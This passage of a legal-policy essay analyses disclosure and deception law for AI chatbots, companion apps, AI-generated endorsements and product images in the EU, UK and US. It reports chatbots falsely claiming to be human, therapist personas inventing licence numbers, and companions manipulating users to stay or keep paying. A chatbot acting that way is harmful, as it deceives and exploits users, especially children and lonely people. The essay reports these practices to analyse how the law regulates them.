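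The worked examples show how little room is left.

| Obvious, so no notice needed | Not obvious, so notice needed |
|---|---|
| Coding assistants open only to professional developers | Helpdesk chatbots whose replies users may take for a person's |
| Internal assistants for trained staff | Realistic avatars in virtual reality |
| Diagnostic tools only for trained health professionals | A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal |
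| AI in a home appliance that only helps operate it | |
| Characters in a single-player game, if all users would realise that no other person can take part | |

The European Commission also lists notices that are not enough on their own: a line in the terms and conditions, a watermark that only software can read, a vague word such as "assistant", a general statement that services on a website use AI, and a purely technical description, such as a statement that the system uses large language models. Billie's profile would probably have fallen short under this list.

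One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The European Commission expects reminders where people may form attachments, as with AI companions, and where being misled is more dangerous, as with health, legal or financial advice. A system must also disclose that it is AI whenever a user asks or seems confused about this. On this reading, the reply "I'm REAL" would be a breach even if a notice at the top of the chat had disclosed that the system was AI.

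The guidelines require a company that mixes human and AI replies to disclose which ones are AI, unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them. It is not enough that a person could step in. The guidelines also require an AI agent that contacts people to carry out a task, such as booking a table, to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for.

Article 50(1) requires only that users be told they are talking to a machine. A page headed "Dr Mia, an AI system" would satisfy it but could still mislead patients about the chatbot's qualifications, which the UCPD still covers. Consumer law may also require a trader to state before a sale that a service runs on AI, even where users can obviously tell they are talking to a machine.

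### American notice laws

Maine and California have written the likely-to-mislead test into statutes about chatbots, and New York has replaced it with a fixed duty.

Maine's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (Maine Legislature, 2025) applies to any business that uses a chatbot or other computer technology to deal with consumers. The business must give clear and conspicuous notice if its use of the technology *may* mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human. A breach counts as a violation of the state's general statute on unfair trade practices.

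The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It excludes customer-service bots, most smart speakers and some game characters. An operator must give notice if a reasonable person *would* be misled into believing the chatbot is human. Users who suffer an injury from a breach can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

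Under New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), in force since November 2025, the operator of an AI companion must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, whether or not users believe otherwise. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, notes that the state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day and that users cannot sue.

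Suppose that 10 per cent of a companion app's users think a person writes the replies. New York requires the app to tell users that they are not talking to a person, however many are misled. The EU also requires notice in this case, because 10 per cent is far more than "almost no doubt". Maine's attorney general could argue that a practice that misleads one user in ten "may mislead" a reasonable consumer. In California, the operator would answer that nine in ten reasonable people were not misled, and a court might accept that. A cautious operator will show the notice anyway, because otherwise it would have to put on file an opinion about whether its product misleads people. In practice, careful companies will therefore treat the California test as a fixed rule, while others have room to litigate it.

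The test also misses the stated purpose of the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis prepared for the vote, describes the aim as addressing the "emotional manipulation risks" of companion chatbots. But a company can manipulate someone who knows that the character is software, and then the notice duty never arises. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York legislator Alex Bores assumes instead that people know they are using an AI and grow attached anyway. Bores sees the reminder as an interruption that may slow the attachment.

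That hope is reasonable but has little evidence behind it. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night would see a notice repeated every three hours only at the start. The communication researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that such reminders could do harm, because a lonely person who confides in a chatbot already knows it is not human and may find the reminder painful. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires disclosure before first use, after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks, which seems better suited to addressing false beliefs.

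California's 2025 law required a reminder every three hours for users whom the operator knew to be minors, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* identified it as the first such law with protections tailored to minors. A new law, SB 1119, replaces those duties with much more detailed ones. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) lists OpenAI among the new law's supporters.

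*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) keeps the reasonable-person notice for everyone. For children, it also requires a notice in suitable language, repeated during long sessions, and default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day that only a parent can change. Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. The bill sets no separate date for deleting the old duties, so they probably end on 1 January 2027, which would leave children in California without a guaranteed reminder for six months.

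A law that requires a notice does little about what a chatbot does after giving it, which is the subject of much of the states' litigation against Character.AI and OpenAI.

### "I am a licensed therapist"

The deception test is also easy to apply to false credentials. State boards license only people, so a chatbot's claim to hold a licence is false whether the user thinks they are talking to a person or a chatbot. In April 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that therapist characters on Meta's AI Studio made up licence numbers when asked about their qualifications. An invented licence number is an express claim about health, which the FTC presumes to be material, and anyone can check the number against a public register.

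Some users think a human therapist is typing, and others think a regulator has approved the software or a clinician supervises it. As with Dr Mia, the label "AI" corrects only the first belief.

The defence that a user created the character, which platforms often raise, is weaker than it sounds. The user may have typed only a name and a two-line description, while the company's model wrote the licence number and the assurance that a patient relied on.

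Several legislatures have banned certain claims outright, without requiring proof that anyone would believe them. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products and their advertising from using terms that indicate or imply that a licensed human is providing the care. Professional licensing boards enforce it, and they only need to interpret the term, not survey patients. Nevada bars companies from representing that their AI can provide mental health care. Advocates want similar rules for other professions. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from a children's advocacy group, would prohibit false claims to provide qualified medical, legal or financial advice.

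Illinois went further in August 2025 and prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI at all unless a licensed professional conducts it. That law does not depend on deception, because it applies equally to a patient who understands what the product is and wants it. California's SB 1119 similarly requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. Such bans are defensible if AI therapy is dangerous, but the legislature has to show that it is. Patients' false beliefs about the therapist would justify only the narrower ban on claiming credentials.

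### "I have feelings for you"

The test starts to fail when a companion chatbot tells a user it loves them. A court would first have to decide whether the statement is false. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI system could have feelings, and a consumer tribunal is poorly suited to settling that question.

American regulators could use the substantiation doctrine to avoid deciding whether a chatbot's declaration of love is true. No company has evidence that its model loves a particular subscriber, so the claim would be deceptive for lack of support, even if nobody could disprove it. But this works only if users take the words as an objective claim, and many take them much as they would a line in a play.

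In a 2024 survey by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two-thirds of 300 Americans attributed at least some capacity for experience to ChatGPT, and people who used it more attributed more. A company therefore cannot say that only eccentric people believe chatbots have experiences. But believing that a particular chatbot is in love with you is a much stronger belief, and a regulator would have to measure it separately among people who use the product.

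Materiality is just as hard to establish, because a subscriber who enjoys affectionate messages may keep paying whether or not the chatbot feels any affection. A regulator would do better to look for factual claims in these messages. "They will delete me if you cancel" is either true or false, and it bears directly on the decision to cancel. A claim that the character has been waiting all day is also material if the user pays to end the wait.

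When the user is a child, lawmakers no longer make the rules depend on what the user believes. Under SB 1119, operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a companion chatbot from telling a child that it is human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. The same duty covers simulating romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, flattering the child excessively, and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. A court can apply these rules without a theory of machine consciousness by reading the transcript and examining what the operator did to prevent such messages.

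New York's second chatbot law, signed on 28 October 2026 and effective 1 January, is broader. It prohibits twelve categories of "unsafe" features for under-18s. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), these include simulated emotions, flattery, personal opinions and the use of something a child confided earlier. The bill's sponsor was worried about chatbots that act sad when a young user stops using them. The attorney general can seek damages and have a chatbot shut down or data destroyed, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

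### "I am on your side"

A chatbot's claim to be loyal is easier to investigate than its claim to love the user, because loyalty concerns what the company built the system to do. If a companion tells a user "I only want what's good for you" while its developers train it to lengthen conversations, the conflict between the promise and the design appears in documents. The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy uses the same reasoning about hidden objectives, and that reasoning fits a companion app better than a disputed historical fact. A therapist persona strengthens the promise, since patients expect a therapist to keep secrets and put them first. If Dr Mia assures a patient that nothing will leave the conversation, a regulator can compare that with what the company does with the data.

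Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School collected 1,200 farewells from six popular companion apps for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). In about two out of five, the character pressured the user to stay. Some characters replied that the user was leaving too soon, some hinted at a secret or a new photograph, and some ignored the goodbye. A few described physically holding the user back. One of the six apps never did this, so the pressure is a design choice and the business can exist without it.

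An experiment then tested the same tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times after people said goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The more coercive messages also made them more willing to quit the app and criticise it to others. The experiment measured only a few extra minutes of chat, so it does not prove lasting dependence. The tactics did not depend on anyone mistaking the companion for a person, so even a perfect AI label would not stop the tactics from working.

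Deception law covers some of the messages that chatbot characters send to keep people online. A character that hints at a photograph when there is none has made a false claim. If the character only begs the person to stay, it has made no false claim, so a regulator would need the unfairness test or the ban on undue influence. In extreme cases, the regulator could use Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm.

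On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information on their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, what they tell users and parents, and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies usually end in a report, often years later, so the inquiry could not by itself decide whether a companion's professed loyalty is a false claim. The FTC's most prominent steps on chatbots since then, the July 2026 proposal and the October subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, do not centre on companions. The companies' answers could still matter a great deal, because a case about loyalty would need records of what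 a company measured and rewarded.

### Choosing a fiction

The strongest objection to regulating personas comes from the many users of companion chatbots who have made an informed choice to talk to a character they know is software, and who enjoy it. De Freitas and colleagues found in other experiments that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. When the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, some users grieved, although nobody had deceived them about what Replika was.

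This objection defeats any rule that treats affection from a machine as a lie, and it also shows the problem with policing every sentence. Suppose a user is writing a detective story with a chatbot, and the detective asks a suspect whether she is a robot. Requiring the model to announce that it is an AI would spoil a harmless game without telling the user anything new. A notice that stays on the screen outside the dialogue would work better, since it lets the character stay in role. The model should step out of the role when the user, rather than the detective, seems to want to know. Companies will sometimes misjudge who is asking, and wrongly interrupting the story does much less harm than wrongly assuring a user that the chatbot is human.

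Consent has limits, however. Someone who agrees to a fictional girlfriend has agreed to invented feelings, but probably not to a character that the company tuned to make cancelling painful. They may not even know about the tuning. The likely-to-mislead test is still useful here because it separates the story from the facts about the product: who runs the character, what it is designed to achieve, what it costs, and who reads the messages.

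New York's new law doesn't draw that line. Bot Mutiny's close reading of the bill, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), points out that the law protects minors and any user whose age the company has not checked, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It covers any generative system that holds an ongoing conversation, whether or not the company markets it as a companion. A customer-service bot is exempt only if it cannot talk about anything else, so a shop's assistant that will also chat about football may be covered. Adults who want a companion with simulated feelings will have to prove their age first. SB 1119 similarly lets operators choose between determining users' ages and applying most of the children's protections to everybody.

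Age checks reduce privacy, and some adults will reasonably refuse them for a product this intimate. But a rule that applied only when an operator knew a user was a child would be worse for children, because it would reward operators for not finding out. The case for fixed rules is strong for a 12-year-old, who cannot give the kind of consent the objection relies on, and weaker for adults. For adults, a clear notice, a truthful answer to a sincere question and an easy way to leave would remove most of the deception and the worst of the pressure, while letting people who want the fiction keep it.

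## Endorsements by people who do not exist

Many users of a companion app know that its characters are invented and enjoy them anyway, but hardly anyone wants endorsements from invented customers. When a company praises its own sleep remedy, buyers know who is speaking and discount the praise. If the company's video shows an AI-generated man saying the remedy helped him sleep, it also claims that someone outside the company took the remedy and slept. That claim is false even if the remedy works exactly as he describes.

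### Endorsers, presenters and virtual influencers

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorsement as any promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion or experience of somebody other than the advertiser. The Guides interpret Section 5 and are not binding by themselves, so the FTC still has to prove deception in court.

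The 2023 revision added that an endorser may merely "appear to be" an individual. One commenter found this ambiguous and suggested that the FTC say so if it meant only virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters with social media accounts. The FTC replied that it also meant the writers of fake reviews and non-existent entities that purport to give endorsements.

An invented customer fails nearly every requirement in the Guides. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience, and the man in the sleep video has neither. If an advertisement represents that the endorser uses the product, he must have used it. If it presents people as actual consumers, they must be actual consumers, or the advertiser must clearly disclose that they are not. His story also implies that other buyers can generally expect similar results, and the company needs evidence for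 that claim. Adding "Results not typical" does not remove the need for evidence, because the FTC tested that phrase and found that it did not adequately correct the impression.

Some invented figures are not endorsers. The Guides give the examples of two shoppers discussing detergent in an obviously fictional commercial and an announcer whom viewers know only as a drug company's spokesperson. A generated presenter who lists the remedy's ingredients and price is like that announcer.

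Virtual influencers are harder to classify. Lil Miquela, who has appeared in fashion advertising, is widely known to be computer-generated. Followers who know this are unlikely to think that somebody wore the jacket she praises, and the brand can argue that she is only its presenter. That argument fails for a realistic character whose account shows breakfasts, airport queues and a skincare routine. Such a character may not need to speak to endorse a product. In the Guides, a student paid by a developer to play its video game endorses the game by appearing to enjoy it, so a character who smiles while using a moisturiser could be endorsing it.

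The label "#ad" tells followers that a brand paid for the post, but they may still believe that the moisturiser improved a real person's skin.

### When only the person is false

Suppose a sound trial shows that the remedy gives a typical user 40 more minutes of sleep a night, and the invented man says he now sleeps about 40 minutes longer. The company could have printed the same result under its own name, and the advertisement is false only in presenting the man as real.

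American law has long been unsympathetic to the argument the company will make, that his existence is not material because buyers get the 40 minutes either way. In *Royal Milling* (1933), the Supreme Court considered firms that called themselves millers but only mixed and bagged flour bought from others. It held that buyers who prefer a miller's flour are entitled to it, even if the flour they are sold instead is equally good. The same reasoning applies to buyers who prefer to hear from a real user. The man's statement that he took the remedy is also an express claim, which the FTC presumes to be material.

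That presumption made sense when a testimonial required finding a customer and hiring a film crew. A company can now generate fifty fictional customers for very little money and include one without thinking much about whether he will help. A defendant could fairly argue that including him is weaker evidence of the company's expectations than it once would have been.

A copy test can show whether the man affects people's decisions to buy. One group would watch him, and another would hear a narrator give the same trial result on the company's behalf. If 30 per cent of the first group and 22 per cent of the second wanted to buy, the man would account for eight percentage points, and the company would struggle to argue that he made no difference. If the figures were the same, the company would have a real defence under Section 5. I expect this defence would rarely succeed for medicines, where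 people look for reassurance from fellow sufferers, and would succeed more often for products like printer paper.

### Whether people can tell

An invented customer misleads people only if they cannot tell that the customer is invented, and the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. In *The Turing Test of Online Reviews* (2024), Balázs Kovács found that people could not tell AI-written reviews from human ones, even when they were paid for accurate answers. They mistook AI reviews for human ones more often than the reverse.

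Weiyao Meng, John Harvey and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"* that human judges told real reviews from fake ones with 50.8 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Language models did no better. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially likely to accept fake negative ones. This matters for a trader whose rival buys fake complaints about it. Under the Guides, such a complaint is not an endorsement, but it can still be deceptive.

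People also struggle to tell generated faces from real ones. In a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, participants were right 48.2 per cent of the time, and they rated the generated faces slightly more trustworthy than the real ones. Image models have improved greatly since then.

It is less clear how people respond once they know an advertisement uses AI. The two tests of labelled AI advertisements described earlier gave mixed results, and neither isolated the effect of believing that a customer exists. A regulator could not use them to prove that the man in the sleep video was material.

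### The American rule on fake reviews

The FTC has tried to spare itself some of this argument. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on 21 October 2024. It forbids a business to write, create or sell a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents any of the following:

- that the reviewer exists
- that the reviewer used the product
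- what happened when the reviewer used it

The word "materially" was a late addition to the first two items. The draft prohibited reviews by someone who "does not exist". Trade associations objected that this would cover satirical reviews, and one asked whether it would outlaw endorsements by people who had since died. The FTC doubted that satire was much of a problem, but it recognised that the draft could unintentionally ban virtual influencers outright.

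The addition means that the FTC must still show that the message gave a false impression and that the falsehood mattered. The definition of a testimonial also still depends on what consumers are likely to believe. But the agency no longer has to prove in each case that fake reviews are a deceptive practice, and it can now seek money for a first offence, which Section 5 alone generally does not allow. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for companies it suspected of breaking the rule, gave the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation. Forty fake reviews could in theory cost a company $2.1 million, though courts decide how to count violations and may impose far less.

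The knowledge required for liability depends on the business's role. Suppose an advertising agency invents the grey-haired man and sells the video to the sleep company. The agency has broken the rule whether or not it knew that this was wrong. The company, which only disseminates the video, is liable if it knew or should have known that the man was invented or his story false. To win civil penalties from either, the FTC must also prove that the business knew, or that the circumstances fairly imply it knew, that the conduct was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. A company that continues after receiving a warning letter will find it hard to claim that it did not know.

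The FTC does not expect businesses to investigate every testimonial, but it expects them to notice warning signs, such as reviews that arrive implausibly soon after purchase or describe the wrong product. A company that supplies the script needs a reasonable basis to believe the words are true of the speaker. The agency alleged that Google had radio presenters record testimonials for a smartphone from a standard script and refused to give them the phone. A company that types a customer's story into a video generator can never have that basis, because there is no real speaker for the words to be true of.

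FTC staff confirmed in their answers about the rule that companies may use AI stock avatars, such as those TikTok offers advertisers, unless the underlying testimonial is false. An avatar could therefore speak the words of a real customer who preferred not to appear on camera. The Guides would still apply to the avatar's appearance. For example, if the customer's acne had only partly cleared, an avatar with perfect skin would exaggerate the treatment's effect.

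### The European and British lists

European law requires even less proof. The EU added fake reviews to the UCPD's list of banned practices in a 2019 amendment that took effect in May 2022. A trader may not submit false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote a product, or commission others to do so. As with every practice on the list, the average-consumer test does not apply, and the authority needs evidence only of what the trader did and that the review was false. In the hypothetical sleep case, the 40-minute trial and the copy test would both be irrelevant.

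Britain's list, in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, similarly bans submitting or commissioning fake reviews, defined as reviews that purport to be, but are not, based on a person's genuine experience. The definition sensibly depends on the experience rather than on who wrote the text, so a customer who asks a chatbot to turn her notes on a hotel into paragraphs has not written a fake review. The CMA can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

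Both lists leave some doubt about whether they cover the sleep video, because a testimonial in an advertisement is not obviously a "review" that somebody has "submitted". The EU entry also mentions endorsements, which reduces the doubt. In either system, the authority could instead rely on the older ban on falsely posing as a consumer.

American, EU and British rules differ most on websites that publish other people's reviews. The American rule exempts a shop that merely hosts them. In the EU, a trader who says its reviews come from real customers must take reasonable steps to check. Britain requires publishers of reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones, whatever they have told readers. The detection experiments support the British approach. If neither people nor software can recognise an AI-written review by reading it, a shop can protect its customers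 only by checking whether the reviewer bought the product, which readers cannot do themselves.

### New York's disclosure law

New York instead requires disclosure of the invented person, whatever the person says. Any business that creates an advertisement for its goods or services must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer in it. The law took effect on 9 June 2026, and Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) describes it as the first such law in the United States. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

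According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026), New York law defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset, made or altered with generative AI or a software algorithm, that is intended to give the impression of a human performer who is not identifiable as any real individual. The definition depends on the advertiser's intention rather than on what viewers believe. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) notes that the performer's presence triggers the duty to disclose, whether or not the advertisement is misleading. The state therefore does not need a benchmark consumer, a survey or proof of materiality.

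Recording Law's *New York's Synthetic Performer AI Ad Law Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the state must prove the advertiser actually knew the performer was synthetic, which is harder than proving that it should have known. The law exempts audio advertisements, promotions for films, games and similar works that use the performer in the same way, and AI that only translates a human performer's speech, an exception Kilpatrick (2025) describes. Consumers have no express right to sue under the law, so the attorney general will probably enforce it, according to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*.

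The table applies the American rules to five versions of the sleep advertisement.

| Version | Endorsement Guides | 2024 rule | New York law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generated presenter lists ingredients and price for the company | Not an endorsement | Not covered | Disclosure required |
| A generated face speaks a real customer's words | The company must disclose that this is not the customer | Lawful if the words are true | Disclosure required |
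| A generated man tells an invented story | Deceptive | Prohibited if the falsehood is material | Disclosure required |
| A written review appears under an invented name, with no picture | Deceptive | Prohibited if the falsehood is material | Not covered |
| A celebrity's cloned face and voice praise the remedy without her consent | Deceptive | Prohibited if viewers would think she really gave the testimonial | Not covered, because viewers can identify her |

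The New York law therefore covers the harmless presenter but not the fake written review. That scope suits a law about the use of synthetic actors better than a law against deception, and SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, supported it. But the sponsors' justification, quoted by the law firm MSK, was that undisclosed synthetic performers make it harder to distinguish fact from fiction.

Complying with New York's law may not satisfy the FTC either. If the caption reads "AI-generated performer", viewers may conclude that an avatar is speaking for a real customer who slept better. The company would also have to tell them that the story is invented, and few companies would want to use the story with that disclosure.

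### Celebrities and doctors

Cloning a real person adds a second falsehood, because that person never said the words. During the FTC's rulemaking, the investor and television personality Mark Cuban wrote that more than 100 consumers had emailed him after misused images of him, or of other investors on the same show, led them to buy fake products. Materiality is rarely in doubt in such cases, because buyers relied on a particular person's reputation.

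The legal theory used against AI-generated endorsements is older than the technology. In 2017 a group of San Diego marketers settled FTC charges that they had sold diet and anti-wrinkle products through fake news sites, bogus celebrity endorsements and invented testimonials. A cloned voice would make such a case easier to prove, because the celebrity can testify that the recording is fake.

For doctors, the Guides add a requirement that the expert must actually have used their expertise to evaluate the product. A cloned video of a real cardiologist fails this even if every qualification on the screen is accurate. An invented cardiologist has no qualifications to begin with. (The EU AI Act separately requires labels on deepfakes.)

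### Rytr and the makers of tools

These rules all apply to people who publish false endorsements or arrange for them. In September 2024 the FTC also tried to hold a company responsible for making false endorsements easy to write.

Rytr sold subscriptions to more than 40 AI writing tools, for purposes such as emails, job descriptions and song lyrics. One tool, "Testimonial & Review", wrote reviews from a product title or a few keywords. The FTC alleged that it added specific details unrelated to what the user typed, so the reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them. According to the complaint, one subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Unlimited text cost $29 a month, so generating that many in one month would have cost about a cent for every 29 reviews.

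The FTC charged Rytr with deception for supplying the means to deceive, and with unfairness for offering a service likely to fill the market with fake reviews. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* reported that the commissioners approved the case 3–2 along party lines. Rytr settled without a trial, and the final order in December 2024 banned it from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials.

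Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that Rytr had not made a false statement to anyone. Liability for supplying the means of deception goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing maker that sold falsely labelled woollens to shops. The shops knew the labels were wrong, but their customers did not. Since then, Ferguson wrote, the FTC had used the theory against suppliers of products that were deceptive in themselves or had no lawful purpose, such as punch boards for illegal shop lotteries, and against people who passed false sales material down a chain. He argued that Rytr's writing tool fit neither category, and that the FTC's theory would also hold pencil and printer makers liable.

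Ferguson accepted that the maker of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive. But the complaint did not identify any published review generated with Rytr. The other dissenter, Melissa Holyoak, criticized the unfairness charge, partly because the FTC had little evidence of consumer harm.

The dissenters had the better argument about the tool. People with a genuine opinion of a restaurant may want help expressing it, and they can delete any detail the software makes up. The dissenters' argument was weaker for the subscriber with 83,000 reviews, because one person could not have hired that many movers. If Rytr could see those totals, it arguably had "reason to know" under Ferguson's own test. A narrower case about how Rytr handled such accounts might have survived the change of administration.

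The broad case, against Rytr, did not last. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December, with Ferguson now chairman, the agency set the Rytr order aside by two votes to none. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) summarises the agency's reasons: the tool was not inherently deceptive, the complaint had not shown that Rytr knew of unlawful use, and the facts did not meet the test for unfairness. The FTC's warning letters to businesses it suspected of using fake reviews carry the same date.

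An American toolmaker's legal risk now depends mainly on how it markets its tool and what it knows about its customers' use of it. A general writing assistant or avatar generator is fairly safe under federal law. A service that advertises "500 five-star reviews by Friday" is not, and a service that ignores repeated evidence that a particular customer is using it to deceive people is probably not safe either. The 2024 rule adds little to this risk because it defines a consumer review as one published on a website or platform, which excludes a draft on a subscriber's screen. The reversal does not help advertisers, because a company that posts a generated review is as responsible for it as if an employee had written it.

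State attorneys general need not follow the FTC and can still apply their own statutes to a tool like Rytr's. Britain's list of banned practices also covers offering traders a service that facilitates fake reviews, so a review generator marketed to British businesses for that purpose could break the law even if no one had posted a review.

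## AI-generated pictures of products

A misleading picture, like an invented customer, can give buyers a false reason to believe a company's claims. In the leading American case, Colgate-Palmolive ran three one-minute television commercials for a shaving cream called Rapid Shave. An announcer promised to prove the cream's power by putting it on tough, dry sandpaper, and a razor then cleared the surface in one stroke. The surface was plexiglass with sand on it, and real sandpaper of that type had to soak for about 80 minutes before it could be shaved. The advertisers had some excuse, because real sandpaper looked like plain coloured paper on the television sets of the time.

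The FTC's hearing examiner thought neither falsehood mattered to buyers, but the commissioners disagreed. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Colgate had conceded that the commercials misstated the soaking time. The remaining question was whether the hidden plexiglass would have been deceptive even if the cream could do everything shown. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965), Chief Justice Warren identified three claims in the commercials: that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that an experiment had confirmed this, and that viewers were watching the experiment. The Court assumed that the first two were true and held that the third was false and material.

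Colgate had argued that buyers care whether a cream works, and that how a company films it is the company's business. Warren answered with older cases about sellers who had lied to get around preferences they thought irrational, such as wanting flour from a real miller or avoiding reprocessed goods. Lying about a celebrity's testimonial is deceptive even if the product is good, and the Court saw no important difference between telling viewers to trust a celebrity and telling them to trust their own eyes. Justice Harlan, joined by Justice Stewart, dissented on this point. He thought that if the claim about the cream is true, the advertiser may choose how to show it. A shop that uses accurate AI-generated pictures would make much the same argument today.

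The ruling does not forbid props. The FTC's original order was so broad that the agency's lawyer told an appeals court it would be deceptive for an actor to praise iced tea while drinking something else. The Supreme Court approved a narrower order, which covered only fake tests and demonstrations offered as proof. Under that order, an advertiser may film happy actors eating mashed potato in place of ice cream. But if the commercial invites viewers to see the ice cream's rich texture for themselves, the potato is deceptive in the same way as the plexiglass.

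The sandpaper commercials therefore made a false product claim, that the cream worked at once, and a false provenance claim, that the camera had recorded it working. A company can now generate a similar demonstration from a one-sentence prompt. An outdoor shop that publishes an AI-generated video of its tent standing up to a gale, captioned "watch it hold", makes the same false provenance claim as Colgate, even if the tent would hold.

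### Four pictures

Studio staging is harder to distinguish from proof in an online shop than on television. Someone who sees an ice cream commercial expects to taste the ice cream before buying much of it, but someone buying a coat online has only the pictures to inspect. A shopper who zooms in on the weave is relying on her own perception. This is a reason to treat some listing pictures as demonstrations, though no court seems to have treated all of them that way.

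| Picture | Product claim | Provenance claim | Likely result under Section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generated picture that matches the coat | True | Implied at most | Lawful, unless shoppers assumed that it was a photograph and this mattered to them |
| A generated picture that flatters the coat | False | Implied at most | Deceptive if the difference would sway buyers |
| A generated before-and-after pair for a skin cream | Depends on the evidence for the cream | False, because nobody used it | Deceptive, even if the cream works |
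| A virtual try-on, which adds the coat to the shopper's own photograph | The coat would look like this on her | Hardly any, because she asked for the image | Deceptive if it hides a poor fit |

The matching picture is correct in everything a buyer can check against the delivered coat. A regulator would have to base its case on the picture's origin alone and, as with the unmarked Alaskan craft goods, prove what shoppers assumed. The shop would weaken its own position by adding the caption "unretouched photo", an express claim that the FTC presumes to be material.

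An AI-generated picture that flatters the product is an ordinary deception case. A model prompted with "heavy grey wool coat" will add a lining, a collar and a drape that nobody at the company chose, and some of these will be better than the real ones. The company is still responsible for them. It could avoid the problem by generating the picture from photographs of the actual coat and having an employee compare the result with a sample.

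The before-and-after pair is the closest to the sandpaper demonstration in FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive. Its only purpose is to let buyers see a result for themselves, but the images don't show a real person before and after two weeks of using the cream. A sound clinical trial would support the claim that the cream reduces redness, but the images would still not be a record of anyone's skin.

A shopper using virtual try-on knows that software made the picture, so there is almost nothing to correct about its origin, but she may be misled about fit. If she tries a coat in sizes 10 and 16 and the software draws the same neat shoulders both times, the images contain no information about fit, although she is probably using them to choose a size. A line on the image reading "shows style, not fit" would help. Each shopper sees a different image, so a regulator would have to sample the images, as with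 chatbot conversations, and compare them with people wearing the coat.

### Burgers and roast beef

American courts have considered idealised pictures most often in disputes about fast food. In September 2023 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit accusing McDonald's and Wendy's of making burgers look bigger than the ones they served. According to a summary by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet, *EDNY judge doesn’t have a beef with Wendy’s and McDonald’s ads* (2023), the judge reasoned that making food look appetising is puffery, but the size of a product is an objective fact. The customer still lost, partly because he had not alleged that he saw the advertisements. He had also conceded that the companies photographed barely cooked patties containing the same amount of meat as the served ones. The web pages also gave calories or weights.

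Tushnet doubts that the concession should have defeated the claim, and the arithmetic supports her. If a four-ounce patty shrinks to three ounces when cooked, a viewer who mistakes the raw patty for a cooked one will expect a burger that weighed more than five ounces before cooking.

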